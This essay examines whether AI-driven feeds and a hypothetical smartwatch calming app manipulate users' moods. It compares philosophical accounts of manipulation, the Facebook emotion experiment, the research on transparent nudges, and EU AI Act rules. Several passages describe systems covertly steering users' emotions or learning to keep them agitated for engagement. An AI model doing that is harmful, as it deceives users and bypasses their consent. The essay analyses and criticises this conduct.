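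The difficulty is the word "sufficiently", since people who disagree about whether an influence is acceptable will also disagree about how much reflection is enough. Sunstein accepts that some vagueness is appropriate. Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, drops the word and describes manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective choice, but people can also disagree about what counts as respect. Klenk objects that many harmless influences don't aim at reflection. For example, a person who tells a joke doesn't wrong the listener by making him laugh without deliberating.

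Sunstein also says little about influence on mood alone. In a footnote, he says that taking someone to lunch to lift his mood is not manipulation if there is no attempt to influence his choices. But he also includes Facebook's experiment on users' emotions among his examples of conduct that can count as manipulative. These remarks are hard to reconcile unless the experiment was also meant to influence users' choices.

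### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account covers feelings directly. On his definition, one person manipulates another if both of these are true:

- He uses some method to get the other person to do, think or feel something.
- He doesn't care whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Suppose a phone is meant to get its owner to bed. It could show her that it is 1 a.m. and her alarm is set for six, which gives her a reason to stop scrolling. Or it could make the feed duller, without telling her, until she gives up. If the designers chose the duller feed only because it worked better, they manipulated her, even though she had a good reason to go to bed.

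Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, extends the account to software whose designers had no bad intentions. A recommender whose function is to keep people watching manipulates them if showing them reasons to watch plays no part in how it chooses videos. He suggests checking this by comparing its method with the one a designer would have picked to reveal reasons.

On this account, almost any influence could count as manipulative. Klenk himself includes many parents of young children, who do what works because the child can't yet follow the reasons. He accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, but he admits that he still has to avoid classing too many AI systems as manipulative. A lullaby and a feed full of ragebait can both count as manipulation, so a designer needs some further principle to decide which one to remove.

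### Faulty feelings and mistakes

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulating someone means trying to move that person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from how they ought to be. Beliefs ought to be true, desires ought to be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions ought to fit the situation. The standard is the manipulator's own view of what is true, worth wanting or fitting, just as a liar has to believe that what he says is false.

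*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a means of getting someone to do what he was not initially inclined to do. A good argument can do that too, so a definition has to specify which means are faulty. Some manipulation works by tricks and some by pressure, which seem to be different things. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts against his own better judgement. Tricks and pressure are therefore both attempts to get someone to make a mistake. This explains the guilt trip well if the daughter still thinks New York is safe enough when she cancels.

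Barnhill builds on Noggle's work but ties manipulation to influence that typically goes against the target's interests. Sunstein makes the common objection that people can be better off for having been manipulated. For example, a salesman might manipulate someone into buying a car that she ends up loving.

Using the manipulator's own standard also excuses sincere people too easily. By that standard, a manager who believes nobody should be angry at work would not be manipulating his staff by secretly soothing them. Barnhill's version uses an objective standard, but then somebody has to decide how angry each person ought to be.

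### Applying the accounts to four cases

In one case, a shop plays slow, pleasant music so that customers stay longer and buy more. In another, a client is panicking over a small mistake at work, and his therapist makes a joke that helps him see how small it is. The other two cases are the smartwatch app and a feed that agitates users because agitation keeps them using it.

Sunstein discusses music in shops and Klenk discusses feeds that maximise engagement. The other verdicts in the table are inferences from the definitions.

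| Case | Susser and colleagues | Sunstein | Klenk | Noggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop music | Probably not, because customers can hear it and guess its purpose | Mildly, though people expect it in a shop | Yes, because the shop uses whatever sells | Only if the shop wants people to buy things they have no good reason to want |
| Therapist's joke | No, because the client knows that she is trying to help | No, because it helps him think | No, unless she would have used any distraction that worked | No, because it brings his fear closer to what the mistake deserves |
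| Smartwatch app | The influence is hidden, but it counts only if the app targets a decision | No if the app targets only his mood; probably yes if it targets a choice | Yes, because the app picks clips to calm him, not to show him reasons to be calm | Only if the designers want him less angry than they think he should be |
| Agitating feed | Yes if the company intends the effect and hides it; otherwise doubtful | Yes if the company intends it; otherwise doubtful | Yes, even if nobody intends it | Yes if the company is trying to make people angrier than the facts justify |

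The accounts differ on the smartwatch case mainly because they disagree about whether changing a mood is enough to count as manipulation. Susser and colleagues and Sunstein define manipulation in terms of decisions and choices, while Klenk and Noggle include feelings. A company will usually want to influence what the man does as well, even if it relies on the narrower definitions to claim that it changes only how he feels. If it earns money from advertising, it probably wants him to stay in the app, and if it is worried about what he will do after the argument, it wants to influence that too.

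Another reason the accounts disagree about the agitating feed is that they differ on whether manipulation must be intentional. Sunstein insists that it must be, but a feed can learn from watch time alone to keep people upset, without anyone planning it. Farina discusses a similar feed, which learns that a user stays longer when angry or afraid and then picks items that make him feel that way. She calls this manipulation because he doesn't know why he is seeing those items, and, following Klenk, she argues that carelessness can be enough to make influence manipulative.

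Intention is the more natural requirement when judging a person's character, but a company can escape it too easily. Someone at the company will usually notice the effect eventually. According to X's former head of product, the company knew that angry replies led to more ragebait. Once managers know that, they can't keep treating the effect as an accident, because leaving the ranking alone is a decision.

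In Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, Sunstein says he likes recommendation algorithms but worries when they exploit people's lack of information or their biases, such as a focus on the short term. An agitating feed exploits that bias if it keeps someone scrolling tonight and they regret it tomorrow.

The therapist may hide the purpose of a particular joke just as well as the app hides the purpose of a clip. But her client came to her for help, and he can ask whether she is trying to cheer him up and expect an honest answer. The man with the smartwatch has no reason to ask, because he doesn't know the app is trying to change his mood.

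A designer can therefore improve the app without deciding which account of manipulation is right. Suppose the app tells the user that he seems tense, based on his watch's readings, and asks whether he would like something calm. He then knows about the influence, has a reason to accept it, and can reflect on it. He can also decline, for example because he is angry for good reason and wants to stay angry for now.

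Disclosure would not justify the agitating feed so easily. Sunstein argues that transparency alone does not justify manipulation, although a person's consent can. A feed with a clear notice saying "we show you posts that upset you, because you stay longer" would still upset people.

### The case for calming people without telling them

A developer might argue that the app doesn't need to tell users it is calming them. Every feed affects mood, the argument goes, so some effect is unavoidable, and a calming feed changes mood only mildly and for the person's good. The developer could then conclude that choosing the calmer feed is not wrong and that users don't need an explanation.

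Every feed affects mood, and Sunstein makes a similar argument about default settings. Somebody has to decide whether an office printer uses one side of the paper or both, so picking a default is not manipulative in itself. But he adds the condition that the person who sets the default isn't hiding or suppressing anything. His argument therefore supports choosing a calmer feed openly but not secretly.

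Affecting someone's mood as a side effect also differs from aiming to change it. A newspaper editor who prints a grim story because it matters will depress some readers. She would be aiming at mood if she monitored one reader's pulse and kept the story from him whenever he seemed tense. The difference is practical as well as moral, because a system that aims at a mood keeps adjusting what it does until it produces that mood. If showing the man otters doesn't slow his pulse, the app can try puppies, then a quiz, and record what worked.

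A company that knows its ranking angers people is responsible for that anger even if it is only a side effect. It can reduce the anger without managing individual users' moods, for example by giving less weight to angry replies. This removes an influence that its own ranking had added, so it needs much less justification than tracking each user's mood and steering it.

Small effects on mood add up across a large platform, even though the developer's claim that the change is mild is often fair for one person on one evening. Suppose a platform lowers the stress of 100 million users by 0.02 standard deviations, which is too little for any of them to notice. If stress follows a bell curve, the share of very stressed users (those more than two standard deviations above the original average) falls from about 2.28% to 2.17%, or roughly 106,000 fewer people.

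The same arithmetic applies to harm. If calmer people are also slightly slower to act on a warning, a change too small to notice in any one person could leave thousands in danger. So the developer can't count the benefit across the whole platform and then dismiss the harm because it is tiny for each person.

Whether small effects also build up from day to day depends on how much of each day's effect remains on the next. If the same share always carries over, the total approaches:

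total effect = daily effect ÷ (1 − share carried over)

With a daily effect of 0.02 standard deviations, the total stays at 0.02 if nothing carries over from one day to the next and reaches 0.20 if 90% does. The mood benefit of warm chatbots faded over a month, which suggests caution about assuming a high figure. But the consequences of an act can outlast the mood behind it. Someone who lets the deadline for a complaint pass because she felt fine that week has still missed it when the feeling wears off.

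Much of the developer's case depends on the claim that the person benefits. Sunstein imagines a manipulator who cares only about the other person's welfare, knows everything relevant and never makes a mistake. If welfare is all that matters, he says, we should celebrate such a manipulator. Real manipulators often have their own interests and usually know less about a person's situation than that person does. Sunstein traces this worry to John Stuart Mill, who used it against coercion.

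The smartwatch app has especially little information, since it can't detect what the argument was about and may often register stress when he isn't stressed. The company that owns it may also profit if he keeps watching.

Sunstein asks why anyone who really cared about a person's welfare would manipulate him rather than try to persuade him. He accepts some reasons, such as an emergency or a person who can't decide for himself. Neither excuses an app that could ask its question in one line. A more plausible reason not to tell the man is that a joke may be less funny once the app has announced it as a treatment. But the app could explain the feature in advance, when he is calm, without interrupting every clip. This doesn't settle what would count as his consent.

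People tend to resent finding out that someone has manipulated them, and Sunstein counts that resentment as a loss of welfare. Hiding the influence prevents this loss only until somebody discovers it. On Susser and colleagues' view, if the app has covertly steered the user's decisions, it has wronged him even if he enjoyed every clip.

The developer's argument gives a platform reason to consider how it affects users' moods, but no reason to hide this from them. The platform can't avoid affecting mood, so it may as well pay attention to the effect, and a slightly calmer feed could do a lot of good.

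### When anger is justified

The argument so far has assumed that a calmer person is better off. Amia Srinivasan argues in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that anger can be a fitting response to injustice even when it leaves the angry person worse off. Telling people to calm down for their own good may therefore wrong them again, because they have to choose between feeling the anger the injustice deserves and looking after themselves.

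Farina describes two views of emotion that help explain what calming someone might take away. On the first view, emotions make a person's values more salient to him, so anger helps him notice that something he cares about is at stake. On the second, the emotion is the moral judgement, and any reasoning comes afterwards to justify it. If the second view is right, a system that removes the anger has changed the person's judgement of what happened without giving him any evidence that the judgement was wrong.

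Suppose an employer underpays a warehouse worker by £60 a month and also pays for the well-being app on her phone. Every payday she opens her payslip, her pulse rises, and the app plays birdsong. She feels better and never asks about the money. After two years she has lost £1,440, and the app's records show that her stress fell quickly each time.

If the employer set this up on purpose, it is manipulation on all four accounts. The influence is hidden and targets her decision about whether to complain. It bypasses her reflection and gives her no reason to be less angry, and it makes her less angry than the employer knows she should be. If the employer hasn't noticed the mistake in her pay, it is much less certain on most of the accounts that the app is manipulative. But she has still lost the money, so asking only whether the app is manipulative would miss a good part of what is wrong with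 it.

Fear can be justified too, and an app that soothes a woman every night could help keep her with a violent partner. A prison that calms men who are angry about how it treats them raises the same problem.

A reasonable reply is that calm can help a wronged person act well. Anger may help the worker recognise that she should complain, but it is a poor guide to how. She could shout at a payroll clerk who had nothing to do with the mistake, and face a disciplinary hearing. If she is calmer, she can compare her payslips with her contract and write to the person who can fix the problem. Farina also accepts that some people would welcome help controlling an emotion that has led them to behave dangerously.

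This reply is right about many cases, and it doesn't conflict with Srinivasan's point, since anger can be fitting and still be a bad state for writing an email. But it depends on the worker remembering what she was angry about, and engrossing entertainment may stop her from thinking it over. A person with a grievance is probably better served by something that slows her pulse and leaves her free to think, such as quiet music, than by a comedy that makes her forget the grievance.

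Plenty of anger is unjustified or out of proportion, and an app that reads a pulse can't be used to distinguish it from justified anger. The app doesn't need to make that distinction. It could offer the worker some music and ask whether she would like a reminder tomorrow about whatever was bothering her. If she still thinks the next day that somebody has wronged her, she will have lost very little by listening to the music.

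The reminder would not be enough if the employer controlled the app, since the employer could leave the reminder out or word it so that nobody accepts. An employer can pay for a calming service, but someone else should decide when it calms people and what it tells them. The same applies to a landlord, an airline or anyone else the user may need to complain about.

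## Getting consent to influence a person's mood

A company can avoid most charges of manipulation by telling people it wants to influence their mood and getting their agreement. But companies and users disagree about what counts as agreement. In the best-known dispute, over an experiment Facebook ran on its users' emotions in 2012, the researchers said users had consented by accepting the company's data policy when they opened their accounts. If accepting a policy is enough, the app in the smartwatch case may already have its user's consent, because he presumably accepted some terms when he installed it.

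### The Facebook emotion experiment

In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether people pick up emotions from their friends' posts. Between 11 and 18 January 2012, they altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people who used Facebook in English.

Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained one from a list of negative words. One group of users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, each targeted post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. An omitted post stayed on the friend's own page and could appear in the feed on another visit. Private messages were unaffected.

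Each group had its own comparison group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. The comparison groups had to be separate because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative words.

The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own status updates. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once that week, and together they wrote more than 122 million words.

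| Friends' posts withheld | Positive words in users' updates | Negative words in users' updates | Total words, compared with the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Down 0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | Up 0.04 points (d = 0.001 as printed) | 96.7% |
| Negative | Up 0.06 points (d = 0.008) | Down 0.07 points (d = 0.02) | 99.7% |

The printed effect size of 0.001 is probably a mistake. The paper gives a test statistic of t = 2.71 for that result, and with two equal groups totalling about 310,000 people, this implies:

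d ≈ 2 × 2.71 ÷ √310,000 ≈ 0.01

The paper also reports a P value below 0.003 for the 0.06-point rise in positive words, but the test statistic it gives corresponds to a P value of about 0.03, so the evidence for that rise is weaker than reported.

All of these effects are tiny. The average user wrote about 200 words that week, so a drop of 0.1 percentage points means roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. Kramer and colleagues reply that small effects add up on a platform of Facebook's size, and that even an effect size of 0.001 would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

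The experiment changed how much people wrote more than it changed their choice of words. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% less. This result also had commercial value, since the paper describes the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging.

### Why word counts are weak evidence of mood

Nobody asked these users how they felt, and a program that counts words will count "happy" as positive in "I'm not happy" and miss sarcasm. Kramer and colleagues point out that counts from the same software correlate with people's own reports and with physical measures of well-being. But even if the counts can distinguish cheerful people from miserable ones, a change of one word in a thousand may not reflect a change in mood.

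The psychologist Tal Yarkoni's *In defense of Facebook* (2014) suggests another explanation. Suppose a user is about to write a post about a wonderful day at the beach when she sees that an acquaintance's father has died. She may decide not to post because it would be tactless, even if the news hasn't made her sad. The effects were so small that only a few such decisions would be enough to produce them.

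The researchers argue that users weren't just copying their friends' words, because seeing fewer negative posts also led them to write more positive words. But tact could also explain this, since people who see less bad news have less reason to keep their own good news to themselves. The word counts also leave out anyone who posted nothing all week, some of whom may have felt too low to write.

The experiment therefore shows that Facebook slightly changed what people wrote, but not whether it changed how they felt. A *Slate* writer, whom Yarkoni quotes, went too far in saying that Facebook had intentionally made thousands of people sad. Users still had a claim to be asked, even if their moods didn't change, because the researchers were trying to find out whether they would.

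### The data policy and the missing ethics review

The paper said that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy and that users gave informed consent by agreeing to it. But someone who agrees to a policy when she opens an account doesn't learn that her friends' happier posts may be missing one week in January. She also can't refuse the experiment and keep the account.

Cornell's ethics board, which reviews research on people, decided that this project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. But the paper credits all three researchers with designing the study, and a later correction confirms that two of them were at Cornell at the time. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the federal research rules known as the Common Rule, so it had no legal duty to arrange a review.

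The journal normally expects research to follow the Common Rule. Verma (2014), the editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the editors had considered the paper appropriate to publish based on what the researchers told them. Verma was still concerned that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

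Salganik's *Emotional Contagion*, part of his book on digital research, says that the dispute may have helped create an ethical review process inside Facebook. Companies may also have learned from it to keep quiet about such experiments.

### The case for the experiment

Yarkoni argues that critics misunderstood Facebook's experiment, which removed some emotional posts from users' feeds and added nothing designed to upset anyone. Facebook also constructs every version of the feed, so there was no natural feed to interfere with. Large web companies run dozens to thousands of experiments a day, mostly to increase revenue, and he finds it odd to single out one whose results were published. In his view, Facebook would keep testing whatever its critics said, so the outrage would probably make it more secretive.

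He adds that friends, parents and employers constantly try to influence us too. He judges influence by whether it serves a person's interests, and he thinks companies can improve people's experience and make money from it.

The argument about constant change is strong. *Terracotta*, a paper on a tool for classroom experiments, similarly argues that a teacher who tries a new method on a whole class exposes the pupils to the same risk of a worse lesson as an experiment would, but learns less. Likewise, a platform that changes everyone's feed on a hunch respects its users no more than one that tests the change on half of them.

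People may even prefer a policy chosen on a hunch to one tested in an experiment. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine areas of life. People often approved of giving everyone policy A or policy B, but disapproved of randomly assigning people to A or B to find out which was better. If that is irrational, some of the anger at Facebook may have been irrational too.

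### Whether people object to the experiment or to what is in it

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, think this result is largely a statistical mistake. They imagine an experiment that gives people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but the experiment is unacceptable to 60%, even though nobody dislikes experiments as such.

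Researchers should therefore compare each person's rating of the experiment with that person's rating of the worse policy. In the studies by Meyer and colleagues, each participant rated only one policy, so Dietvorst and colleagues paired ratings from different people. They used new data from 99 participants to estimate how closely one person's two ratings would agree. Across the seven of nine scenarios they reanalysed, the experiments averaged 3.48 for acceptability and the worse policies 3.44, so the apparent aversion to experiments disappeared.

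They did not reanalyse the other two scenarios, both medical, because they thought the descriptions themselves made the experiment look bad. One of them describes a doctor as unsure how to treat his patients, but only in the version with the experiment.

The original team replied in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020). They ran five further studies in which the same people judged both policies and the experiment comparing them, and concluded that people can object to an experiment while approving of both policies. This design avoids the pairing problem, so some aversion to experiments is probably real, though how common it is remains less clear.

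Whoever is right, this finding doesn't help Facebook much, because it concerns policies that people would accept individually, and hardly anyone would accept a permanent feed that hid their friends' good news. Dietvorst and colleagues say that the famous corporate experiments, including Facebook's, angered people because they included something objectionable in itself. A test of two quiet playlists among people who had asked for quiet music would be much easier to defend.

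The claim that platforms alter feeds all the time shows only that Facebook's experiment was no worse than much other unannounced testing, and users haven't agreed to that testing either. According to *Terracotta*, people have objected strongly when technologies enrolled them in experiments without their consent, and they weren't objecting simply to the research itself.

### Small risks and practical consent

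American research rules sometimes allow an ethics board to waive consent when the risk is minimal and asking would be impractical. One commenter on Yarkoni's essay argued that the Facebook experiment qualified, because users see news of deaths and illnesses in their feeds anyway. Another replied that nobody had known the size of the effect beforehand, and asked what it might do to someone contemplating suicide. The first answered that people can imagine a disaster in almost any study, and that boards have to judge what is likely.

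That answer is reasonable for the average user, but an average effect of 0.02 is weak evidence about the few people most at risk. A board could have asked Facebook how it would notice if one of them came to harm.

Asking for consent was also more practical than Facebook's defenders suggest. A study needs about 39,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, or roughly 157,000 people for four groups. Yarkoni put Facebook's users at over half a billion, so fewer than one in 3,000 would have had to volunteer. Detecting the smaller effects would have required roughly four to six times as many people, and volunteers may differ from other users, but these limits are common in research.

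Volunteers can consent to an experiment without knowing which group they are in. Facebook, for example, could have told volunteers that it might show them more or less emotional material than usual for a week. Rethinking Clinical Trials, in its summary of a talk by Michelle Meyer, suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking them to help find out. If advance notice would ruin a test, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends explaining the test to participants afterwards.

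### Four ways of getting consent

A calming app has less excuse than Facebook for not asking users' consent, because its influence lasts as long as the feature does and its whole purpose is to change their mood. The table compares four ways it could get consent. The next section covers whether any of them is legally valid.

| Form of consent | What the person must know | How to withdraw | Children and people too distressed to decide |
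|---|---|---|---|
| General terms of service | That the company may personalise or test its service, usually without details | Often only by closing the account | No special protection |
| Opting in to a named feature | Which signals the app reads, what it changes, and who profits | Turn off the feature and keep the app | A parent agrees and the child can still refuse; the app doesn't invite anyone to sign up while distressed |
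| Standing instruction given when calm | All of that, plus what will trigger the instruction and what will follow | Cancel it at any time, including when upset | Useful to adults who know how they get; a child's instruction should expire quickly |
| Asking in the moment | That the app is guessing, what it is offering, and for how long | Say no, or stop partway through | The question must be simple, and silence means no |

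Agreeing to general terms of service is enough consent for things users already expect, such as a music service recording which songs they skip. It is a poor form of consent to having their pulse read and their mood steered, because users would have to guess that this was happening before they could object. It is also unreasonable to make users close their account to refuse one feature, especially if the account holds ten years of playlists.

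Asking users to opt in to a named feature solves most of the consent problem, provided the name describes what the feature does. "Calmer clips when your pulse is high" is clear, while "wellness personalisation" could mean anything. But someone who agreed in March may have forgotten by November and not know why his feed is full of animal videos, so the feature also needs a visible sign while it is working.

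Asking someone while he is upset gives the most current answer, but he may tap "yes" just to make the question go away. The app should ask only for something he can easily undo, such as ten minutes of clips. It shouldn't use that moment to sell him a subscription or get permission to share his health data. If he says he is in danger or might hurt himself, the app should give him a way to reach a person instead of offering comedy.

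A parent can judge how an app uses a child's data, but may want a calming feature mainly because it keeps the child quiet. A ten-year-old who is upset about being bullied needs somebody to find out why he is upset. So a child should keep the right to refuse even if a parent agrees, and an app that calms a child repeatedly should suggest that he talk to an adult he trusts.

### When a calm decision conflicts with an angry one

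An instruction such as "When I am upset, show me comedy" is attractive because the person giving it knows himself and has time to think. It also means the AI doesn't have to tell him before every joke that it is trying to change his mood.

A problem arises if the app follows the instruction and he angrily tells it to stop. Similarly, Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his later pleas to be released. One might argue that the instruction the man gave while calm should also take priority, since he gave it for exactly this situation.

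But Ulysses' sailors knew that the Sirens were nearby, and letting him go would have killed him. The app is guessing from the man's pulse, and with the hypothetical watch described earlier, more than two-thirds of its alarms are false. If he turns off the comedy by mistake, he only misses some entertainment. His refusal in the moment should therefore always override his earlier instruction. He could still ask the app to discourage him a little, for example by showing a note he wrote, such as "you usually regret watching fights", next to the off switch.

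A controlling partner with access to a woman's phone could also tell the app to soothe her whenever she is frightened. The app should ask the account holder to confirm the instruction privately and remind her of it regularly, and it should never suppress warnings or messages. These precautions can't protect someone whose partner knows all her passwords, which is a good reason never to run a calming feature invisibly.

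### Whether telling people spoils the effect

Companies might say they can't ask for consent because the influence would stop working. *Nudgeability*, a review of research on nudges (changes to how a choice is presented that leave all the options open), describes the common belief that nudges work only "in the dark". If people notice that someone is steering them, they may feel their freedom is threatened and do the opposite, a response psychologists call reactance.

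Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, tested this with 214 students in Rotterdam. Each student received €10 and decided how much to give to a fund that buys up carbon emission permits. One group typed in an amount. Four other groups saw a button preset to €8, which they could press or reject for another amount. Of these, one received no explanation, one read that the preset amount might influence their decision, one read that it was meant to encourage higher contributions, and one read both statements.

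The preset amount raised contributions. Explaining its purpose, with or without a warning about its influence, made no significant difference. The result for the warning alone was inconclusive. The researchers also asked participants whether they felt angry or felt that their freedom was threatened, and found no evidence that disclosure increased either feeling.

However, with about 43 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more, so disclosure could have weakened the nudge noticeably without the researchers finding out. Bruns's doctoral thesis, *Environmental Policy* (2019), added participants from Hamburg and again found that disclosure did not make the preset amount less effective.

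Larger bodies of evidence support the same conclusion. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 23 publications. SInnoPSis (2025), a research group that includes some of the paper's authors, says the results show that transparent nudges work at least as well as covert ones. However, 88% of the effects came from preset options, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory.

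Disclosure doesn't seem to annoy people much, either. *Defaults at Work*, a paper on standing desks, cites several studies in which disclosure didn't affect people's sense of autonomy or their satisfaction with their choice. In *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*, telling shoppers about a preselected grocery basket substantially affected how acceptable they found it.

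Telling people that you are trying to change their mood may make the attempt less effective. A preset donation can still work after someone has explained it, simply because accepting it takes less effort. But a joke depends partly on surprise, and "we are now going to calm you down" is irritating to read during an argument. *Affective Automotive User Interfaces* (2020), a review of systems that regulate drivers' emotions, warns that music openly chosen to change a driver's mood might cause reactance.

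In a study described in the same review, angry drivers who listened to music they had chosen reacted faster than angry drivers without music, and about as fast as drivers in a neutral state. The music did not significantly change the emotions they reported. People may therefore benefit from music they have knowingly chosen, even when it doesn't improve their mood. The phone app by Rochi and colleagues, which makes videos less arousing, also works with users' knowledge, since they turn it on themselves.

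If users are told about a feature, expecting it to help could also make it seem more helpful than it is. This happened with a lake video, which people praised even though it hadn't measurably reduced their stress.

The research on nudges makes it hard to accept, without a test, that clips calm people less when they are offered openly than when they are used secretly, though it doesn't prove that they work equally well. A company that wants to keep the secret should have to prove that openness weakens the effect. Even if it does so a little, giving users the chance to refuse is worth the loss.

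### The smartwatch app, redesigned

Suppose the company gives its calming feature a plain name, "calm breaks", and leaves it off until the man turns it on. The app invites him to do so on a quiet afternoon, never just after his watch has raised an alarm. The screen reads:

> "If the heart rate from your watch suggests you're tense while you're using this app, we can offer you ten minutes of something quieter. We'll often guess wrong, because exercise and excitement can look like stress. Your heart rate data stays on your phone. We show no adverts during these breaks, and we never hide messages or alerts."

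Below this text are two buttons of the same size, "Turn on" and "No thanks". The company has to make every sentence in the text true, including the one about adverts, which removes one of its reasons to keep him watching.

If he turns the feature on, he chooses the entertainment, such as animal clips, quiet music or particular comedians. Naming the comedians matters because annoyed people may avoid insulting humour. He also decides whether the app should ask him each time, which is the default, or start by itself. If he lets it start by itself, the app repeats his instruction back to him, for example "When I seem tense, show me animal clips", and asks after a month whether he still wants it.

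A few weeks later he has the argument and opens the app. It shows him one question:

> "Your watch suggests you might be tense. Would you like ten minutes of animal clips?"

He can answer "Yes", "No" or "I'm not tense". The question doesn't call him angry, because the watch can't detect anger and he may not want to hear it. If he doesn't answer, the question disappears after a few seconds and his feed doesn't change. If he refuses, the app doesn't ask again that day.

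If he accepts, a strip stays at the top of the screen throughout:

> "Calm break: 8 minutes left. Turn off"

Tapping the first part of the strip shows him why the clips are there, including the time of the high reading and the choice he made. Tapping "Turn off" brings back his ordinary feed immediately. The app doesn't ask him for a reason or offer one last video, as a companion chatbot might. In the settings, one tap turns calm breaks off permanently and deletes the stored readings.

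When the ten minutes are up, the clips stop and nothing else starts automatically. The app asks whether he wants a reminder tomorrow about whatever was bothering him, in case he has good reason to be angry. He doesn't have to say what the argument was about, and he can write the reminder himself. If he turns down three offers in a row, the app stops making them until he turns them back on in the settings.

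## What the law forbids and requires

European Union law already requires part of the smartwatch app's redesign, mainly through rules on reading the man's pulse and using his data. The EU also bans manipulative AI, but the ban has a high threshold, and an app that secretly sends an angry man otter clips will usually fall below it. These were the rules in November 2026.

### The ban on manipulative AI

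The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. It also covers companies based elsewhere if people in the EU use what their systems produce. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as lawmakers amended it in July 2026. The ban applies only if a system meets all three of these conditions:

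1. **Technique.** It uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. **Distorted behaviour.** The aim or the effect is to weaken people's ability to make an informed decision, to an appreciable degree, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
3. **Significant harm.** This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

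The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets these conditions. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the guidelines aren't binding, so a court could disagree with them.

The clips in the smartwatch case could count as manipulative, because the man doesn't know why he is seeing them and the guidelines give background sounds or images that alter mood as an example of a manipulative technique. They aren't subliminal, because he can see them. DLA Piper (2025) and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* both report that no human intention is necessary, although the word "purposefully" seems to require it. A feed that learned from watch time alone to keep people upset could therefore meet the first condition, even if nobody at the company planned it.

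The second condition is about decisions, so changing the man's mood is not enough. The company could argue that he decides better when he is calm, which is plausible if he was about to send someone a threat. It is less plausible if the clips make him forget a complaint he had good reason to file. According to Freshfields, a distorting effect need only be likely or possible, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that a particular user changed his mind.

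The app will usually not meet the third condition, because watching otters for ten minutes rarely hurts anyone. In its guidelines, the Commission describes a very similar case, a music platform that infers listeners' emotions and recommends songs to suit their mood while limiting depressing ones. It considers this unlikely to cause significant harm, and says the same of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission is therefore willing to allow some hidden influence if it is harmless or good for the person.

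The answer could change if the app's nightly soothing helped keep a woman with a violent partner. The harm would be grave, and the company might have foreseen it. But Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) points out that the distorted behaviour has to cause the harm, and she may have had many other reasons to stay.

It is also unclear whether small harms to many people can together count as significant harm. The Act mentions significant harm to a "group of persons", which might cover a feature that makes millions of people slightly slower to respond to warnings. A company could reply that no individual suffered significant harm.

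A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. It applies when the system distorts the person's behaviour and causes significant harm, even if it uses no manipulative technique. Anger after an argument isn't a vulnerability of this kind. An app that keeps upset children watching late into the night runs a greater risk of breaking the ban than one that does this to adults, because children are vulnerable by age.

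A company that breaks either ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

The Act also prohibits using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. A system that flagged the man as a likely attacker because of his pulse and his taste for street fights would probably break this rule. Software may still support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, such as a threat he has sent.

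### Emotion recognition

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data about a person's body and behaviour, such as a pulse reading. The Act doesn't treat physical states like tiredness as emotions, so a company might claim that its watch detects only a physical state. That argument is weak if the app chooses clips because the man seems tense or angry.

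In the EU, employers, schools and universities may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the guidelines, this exception is narrow and doesn't cover general monitoring of stress at work, even to protect employees' health. An employer therefore couldn't justify a well-being app that reads workers' pulses and plays birdsong on payday on the grounds that stress is unhealthy. This ban doesn't require proof of significant harm, so it is much easier to apply to the underpaid warehouse worker than the ban on manipulation. Under that ban, a regulator would have to show that the app changed her decision and significantly harmed her.

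Elsewhere, companies may use emotion recognition but must tell people about it. This duty falls on the company that runs the feed, because the man uses the app only privately. The notice must reach people no later than their first contact with the system, Addleshaw Goddard explains, so the company can't wait for a complaint before mentioning the pulse readings. The notice must also be clear and accessible, as William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations* notes.

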